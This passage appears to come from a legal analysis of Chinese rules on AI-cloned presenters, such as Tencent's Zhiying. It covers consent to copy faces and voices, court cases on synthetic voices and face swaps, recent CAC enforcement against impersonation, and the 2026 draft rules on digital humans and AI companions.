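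Recent enforcement has focused on deception. On 6 November 2026 Xinhua carried a CAC announcement that a campaign against AI impersonation of public figures had removed more than 47,000 items and penalised 3,961 accounts. Some accounts on WeChat, Douyin and Xiaohongshu had copied celebrities' faces or voices without permission to sell goods. Two WeChat accounts had used AI effects to spread rumours, including that public figures had Alzheimer's disease. The CAC also acted against platforms with serious problems but didn't name them. It didn't report how many of the items lacked a label or which tools had made them.

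On the same day, the technology news site IT之家 reported in *利用 AI 生成涉军虚假信息等* (2026) that the authorities had closed a group of accounts for harmful content about the military, including false information made with AI. Such cases relate more to Article 6's ban on false news than to the labelling rules. Neither the Provisions nor the Measures sets a specific fine for a missing label. Both refer to penalties in other laws, and the Provisions call for heavier punishment when the consequences are serious.

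## Consent to copy a person's face or voice

A correctly labelled video can still be unlawful if its presenter copies someone who never agreed to it. Chinese law generally requires separate consent for a cloned presenter, meaning that the person agrees specifically to that use of their personal information. An example is a statement such as "I agree that this company may build a digital human from my face and voice for its product videos." Ticking a box to accept Zhiying's terms of service does not count as separate consent.

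Consent must come from the person whose face or voice is being copied. If a marketing manager uploads a colleague's video and accepts Tencent's terms, that doesn't count as the colleague's consent. Owning the copyright in the video isn't enough either, because copyright covers only the recording and the colleague keeps the rights in their face and voice.

Huang warns retailers that an endorsement deal with a performer doesn't imply a right to make, train, copy and operate a digital version of them. He advises companies to get express permission for the performer's likeness, voice, name and performing image, and to specify the products, places, channels and period the permission covers.

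### Article 14 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions

Article 14 applies when a service provider or technical supporter offers a function for editing faces, voices or other biometric information. The company must prompt its user to inform the person being edited and obtain that person's separate consent. In Zhiying's case, Tencent gives the prompt, and the customer who uploads the footage must inform the person in it and obtain their consent.

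According to Han Kun's *虚拟数字人系列之六* (2022), a guide to deep synthesis for makers of digital humans, the clause in the CAC's January 2022 draft covered only "significant" editing functions and allowed exceptions under other laws. The final article contains neither qualification, so its wording covers an editor who replaces one sentence of an interview with a cloned voice as well as a customer who builds a whole presenter.

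A company could argue that Article 14 does not cover a newly generated presenter, because it mentions only "editing" biometric information, while Article 15, on security assessments, refers to "generating or editing" it. The argument is weak for a clone, which starts from footage of a real person, and it would achieve little because other laws also protect the footage.

### Faces and voices as sensitive information

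The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, gives extra protection to sensitive information. Article 28, quoted in Wang Yuan's (王苑) *敏感个人信息的概念界定与要素判断*, defines this as information that, if leaked or misused, could easily harm a person's dignity, physical safety or property. The article lists biometric information as an example.

An organisation may process sensitive personal information only for a specific purpose, with sufficient need and strict protective measures. *敏感个人信息保护的基本问题* (Wang Liming 王利明, 2022) summarises the rule as "specific purpose plus separate consent". The organisation must assess the impact of the processing beforehand and explain to the person why it is necessary and how it affects them. A parent or guardian must consent for a child under 14.

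Lawyers disagree about whether every picture of a face is sensitive. The lawyer You Yunting (游云庭, 2026) describes two readings in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*. On the stricter reading, faces and voices are biometric information, and using them always requires separate consent. On the other, sensitivity depends on context. An ordinary photograph not used for identification is normally not sensitive, but a face scan for logging in is, and so is a picture turned into a degrading fake. A cloned presenter is probably sensitive on both readings, because the software reproduces the features people recognise someone by, and a convincing copy could damage that person's reputation or help a fraudster.

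People can withdraw their consent. Under Articles 15 and 47 of the law, the organisation must then delete the information, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. The law doesn't specify what happens to videos already online.

### Whether Tencent must verify the consent

Article 14 requires Tencent to prompt users to get consent, but doesn't expressly require it to see proof. Article 9 requires a provider to check a user's real identity, by means such as a mobile number, an identity card number or a company's registration code, before letting the user publish. This identifies the uploader but doesn't establish who appears in the footage. Tencent might recognize a film star's face when it reviews uploads, but probably not the face of a user's colleague.

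Han Kun's 2026 survey of AI rules interprets the Provisions as requiring a stand-alone consent window within the editing process. That works when customers clone themselves, but when they clone someone else, the customer clicks "agree" on behalf of the person being cloned. The firm's 2022 guide went further and advised operators of digital humans to inform the person being cloned and obtain separate consent themselves.

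Responsibility for consent also depends on Tencent's role under the Personal Information Protection Law. If the customer decides why and how to use the footage and Tencent only follows instructions, the customer is mainly responsible for consent. If Tencent also uses the footage for its own purposes, such as improving a general speech model, it needs its own legal basis. Article 69 makes an organisation that controls the processing liable for resulting harm unless it can prove that it was not at fault. Tencent therefore has a strong reason to verify consent, even though Article 14 of the deep synthesis rules leaves it to the customer to ask for it.

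### The Civil Code and the Beijing voice case

The Civil Code protects likeness and voice separately from personal data. Article 1019 forbids making, using or publishing a person's likeness without consent, with limited exceptions such as unavoidable use in news reporting. It specifically covers forging a likeness with information technology. Article 1023 extends the rules on likeness to voices.

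The Beijing Internet Court applied the voice rule to AI in April 2024. The claimant, a voice actor surnamed Yin, had recorded audio works for a media company, which owned the copyright in the recordings. The media company gave her audio to a software company and allowed it to use, copy and modify the recordings for commercial purposes. The software company used the audio to make a text-to-speech product, which it sold through a cloud platform. A dubbing app connected to the product through a programming interface, and Yin found a synthetic version of her voice in videos circulating online. She sued the app's operator, the media company, the software company, the cloud platform and a reseller.

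The court held that Yin's rights extended to a synthetic voice if listeners could connect it with her by its timbre, intonation and style of pronunciation. The media company's copyright did not give it the right to let others use her voice for AI. The court ordered the media and software companies to pay 250,000 yuan (about 35,000 dollars) in damages. It also ordered the software company and the app's operator to apologise. The app's operator, the platform and the reseller didn't have to pay damages because the court found them not at fault.

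When Zhiying trains a clone from a customer's upload, Tencent more closely resembles the software company in Yin's case than the app operator. A customer's assurance that it "owns the recording" would be a poor defence, since the media company in that case owned the recording too.

In June 2024, the same court ruled on a face-swapping app that had used a performer's short videos as templates, letting customers put their own faces on her body. The court found no infringement of her likeness, because viewers couldn't recognise her without her face. But it found that the app's operator had infringed her personal information rights by processing her original videos without consent. Under this ruling, a company can need a person's consent to process their videos even if nobody can recognise them in the result.

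The Supreme People's Court gave further guidance on 7 September 2026 in its opinions on AI disputes. You reports that developers may generally train models on information that people have lawfully made public, within reasonable limits and unless the person has expressly refused. He thinks the court wanted to allow similar use of faces and voices but couldn't do so openly because of the statute. He also doubts that courts would accept a platform's user terms as blanket consent to use sensitive information. The relaxation concerns model training, so it offers little support to a customer who wants a digital copy of one identifiable person.

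### What Zhiying requires before cloning

Zhiying's own procedure is undocumented, apart from the basic step of uploading pictures, video and audio. The important unknowns are:

- whether Tencent compares the face in the footage with the customer's identity document
- whether the person must read out a statement or sign an authorisation
- whether staff review the request before training begins
- how someone can have a clone and its source footage deleted

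Tencent Cloud's *Custom Image or Voice Practical Tutorial* (2025) belongs to the separate product for businesses, so it can't fill these gaps.

Other companies describe fuller consent procedures. Southern Metropolis Daily (2026), in *人脸生意经再调查*, investigated platforms where people license their faces for AI productions. One of them, Mirafans, says it checks the person's identity and ownership of the rights, then obtains separate consent to a stated use, scope and period, followed by a signed electronic authorisation. It also lets people withdraw. Another, Xinzhua AIGC (新爪AIGC), gives the person 24 hours to confirm each buyer's request and says its licences don't cover model training. These are the platforms' own descriptions, and the newspaper warns in its headline that theft and reuse of faces are hard to avoid. A blogger who had licensed his face told the reporters that people hardly read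 user agreements when they register for an app and might be no more careful when uploading their likeness.

### A user who clones himself

The simplest case is a teacher who uploads footage of himself to make lessons. He is both the user and the person being edited, so no one else's consent is needed. Tencent still needs his separate consent for any use of his face and voice that it controls, and a stand-alone window describing that use would probably be enough.

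The practical risk is that the uploader isn't the person whose face or voice is being copied. A phone number wouldn't reveal this. Asking the uploader to read a random sentence on camera and comparing their face with their identity card would provide much better evidence, but would require collecting more biometric information.

### An employer that keeps a former employee's clone

If a shop makes a digital clone of a sales assistant and she later resigns, her employment contract doesn't settle whether the shop can keep using the clone. The Personal Information Protection Law lets employers process some information without consent when staff management requires it, but a clone used in advertisements hardly qualifies. The shop needed her separate consent to make the clone, and she can withdraw that consent.

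The Civil Code gives her another way to end the shop's use of her likeness. Under Article 1022, either side can end a likeness licence with no clear term after reasonable notice. If the licence has a fixed term, she needs a legitimate reason to end it early and may have to compensate the shop. Article 1023 applies the same rules to her voice.

Existing videos are harder to deal with. Huang recommends that contracts specify how the company will take the digital human offline, delete the data and handle old material and model parameters. Without such terms, the shop should at least stop making new videos once she withdraws consent. Leaving the old ones up would be risky, because publishing them is a continuing use of her likeness.

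### A user who uploads a celebrity's footage

Public footage of a celebrity doesn't come with permission to clone their face or voice. An advertisement that used a clone made without permission would infringe the celebrity's rights in their likeness and voice, even if it carried a correct AI label.

In announcing its November 2026 campaign against impersonation, the CAC described sellers who used photographs of celebrities' relatives or altered versions of a celebrity's image, and accounts that posted emotional first-person messages in a public figure's name to attract followers. One account on Kuaishou generated content showing public figures in vulgar dances and intimate scenes. Users therefore can't safely get around the rules by changing a few features or avoiding a direct sales pitch.

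Tencent could share the liability. In a case about an "AI companion" app, users gave virtual companions a public figure's name and picture. The court held the company responsible, rather than treating it as a neutral host, because its product design and algorithms had encouraged the uploads. Han Kun's *虚拟数字人系列之二* notes that the Supreme People's Court chose this as a model case in April 2022. A menu of unauthorised celebrity voices would encourage copying in the same way, though a general cloning tool doesn't. The Civil Code also requires a platform to take necessary measures, such as removing the video, when a victim complains.

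### A character's voice taken from an actor

Tencent's demonstration with the character Ye Wenjie raises a different problem, because a fictional person can't consent. The studio may control the character and own the recordings, but Yin's case suggests that it can't license an AI copy of the actor's voice without the actor's agreement. If a different actor dubbed the role, the studio would need the dubbing actor's consent to copy the voice.

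The claim depends on whether listeners can recognise the actor. A heavily altered voice, or one blended from several performers, might not be recognisable as anyone's. The actors could still object to their recordings being used for training, by analogy with the face-swapping case.

### The 2026 draft rules on digital humans

The CAC accepted comments on its April 2026 draft rules for digital humans until 6 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* listed the draft as still being processed after that date, and the rules are not yet binding.

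Article 7 of the draft would require separate consent, after full notice, before anyone used sensitive personal information to model a digital human or generate its appearance. This largely repeats existing law, but it would apply to any organisation or individual and make clear that building a clone requires consent. Tang (2026) reports a related ban in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, on digital humans with a specific person's identifiable traits unless that person consents. That ban might cover a lookalike built without any footage of the person.

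The larger change is that a digital human would have to be deregistered once the person withdrew consent, according to Han Kun's *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026). For the former sales assistant, this would mean retiring her clone as well as deleting her data. The draft also contains rules on the dead and protects well-known stage names and online names. Another clause protects the personal information and career choices of performers who control digital humans with their own movements, but it wouldn't obviously help the sales assistant, because software drives her clone.

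Users would share many of the provider's duties, including content review and emergency response. The provider would need service agreements with its users and technical supporters that cover how they collect, use and store data. Tencent could use these agreements to demand evidence of consent, although none of the published summaries mentions an express duty to verify it.

CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) lists proposed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious breaches or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan where a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The Personal Information Protection Law already allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover in serious cases, so it would remain the greater financial risk for a company of Tencent's size.

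### The 2026 measures on human-like interactive AI

A separate set of rules, the interim measures on human-like interactive AI, took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services, such as virtual partners and AI companions, that provide continuing emotional interaction by simulating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the measures do not cover services without ongoing emotional interaction.

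A tool that only produces video is therefore not covered, however human its presenter looks. Hong Kong China News Agency's report on the measures lists video among the ways a covered service may interact with people, but a finished Zhiying video does not interact with the viewer.

Zhiying's livestream hosts come closer to being covered by the measures because they can respond to an audience. A host that answers questions about a rice cooker resembles customer service, which the measures exclude. If a company used a cloned presenter as a companion that talked to the same customer every night, the measures would probably apply. The company would then need the customer's separate consent to train models on sensitive information the customer shared, as well as consent from the person whose face and voice it had copied.
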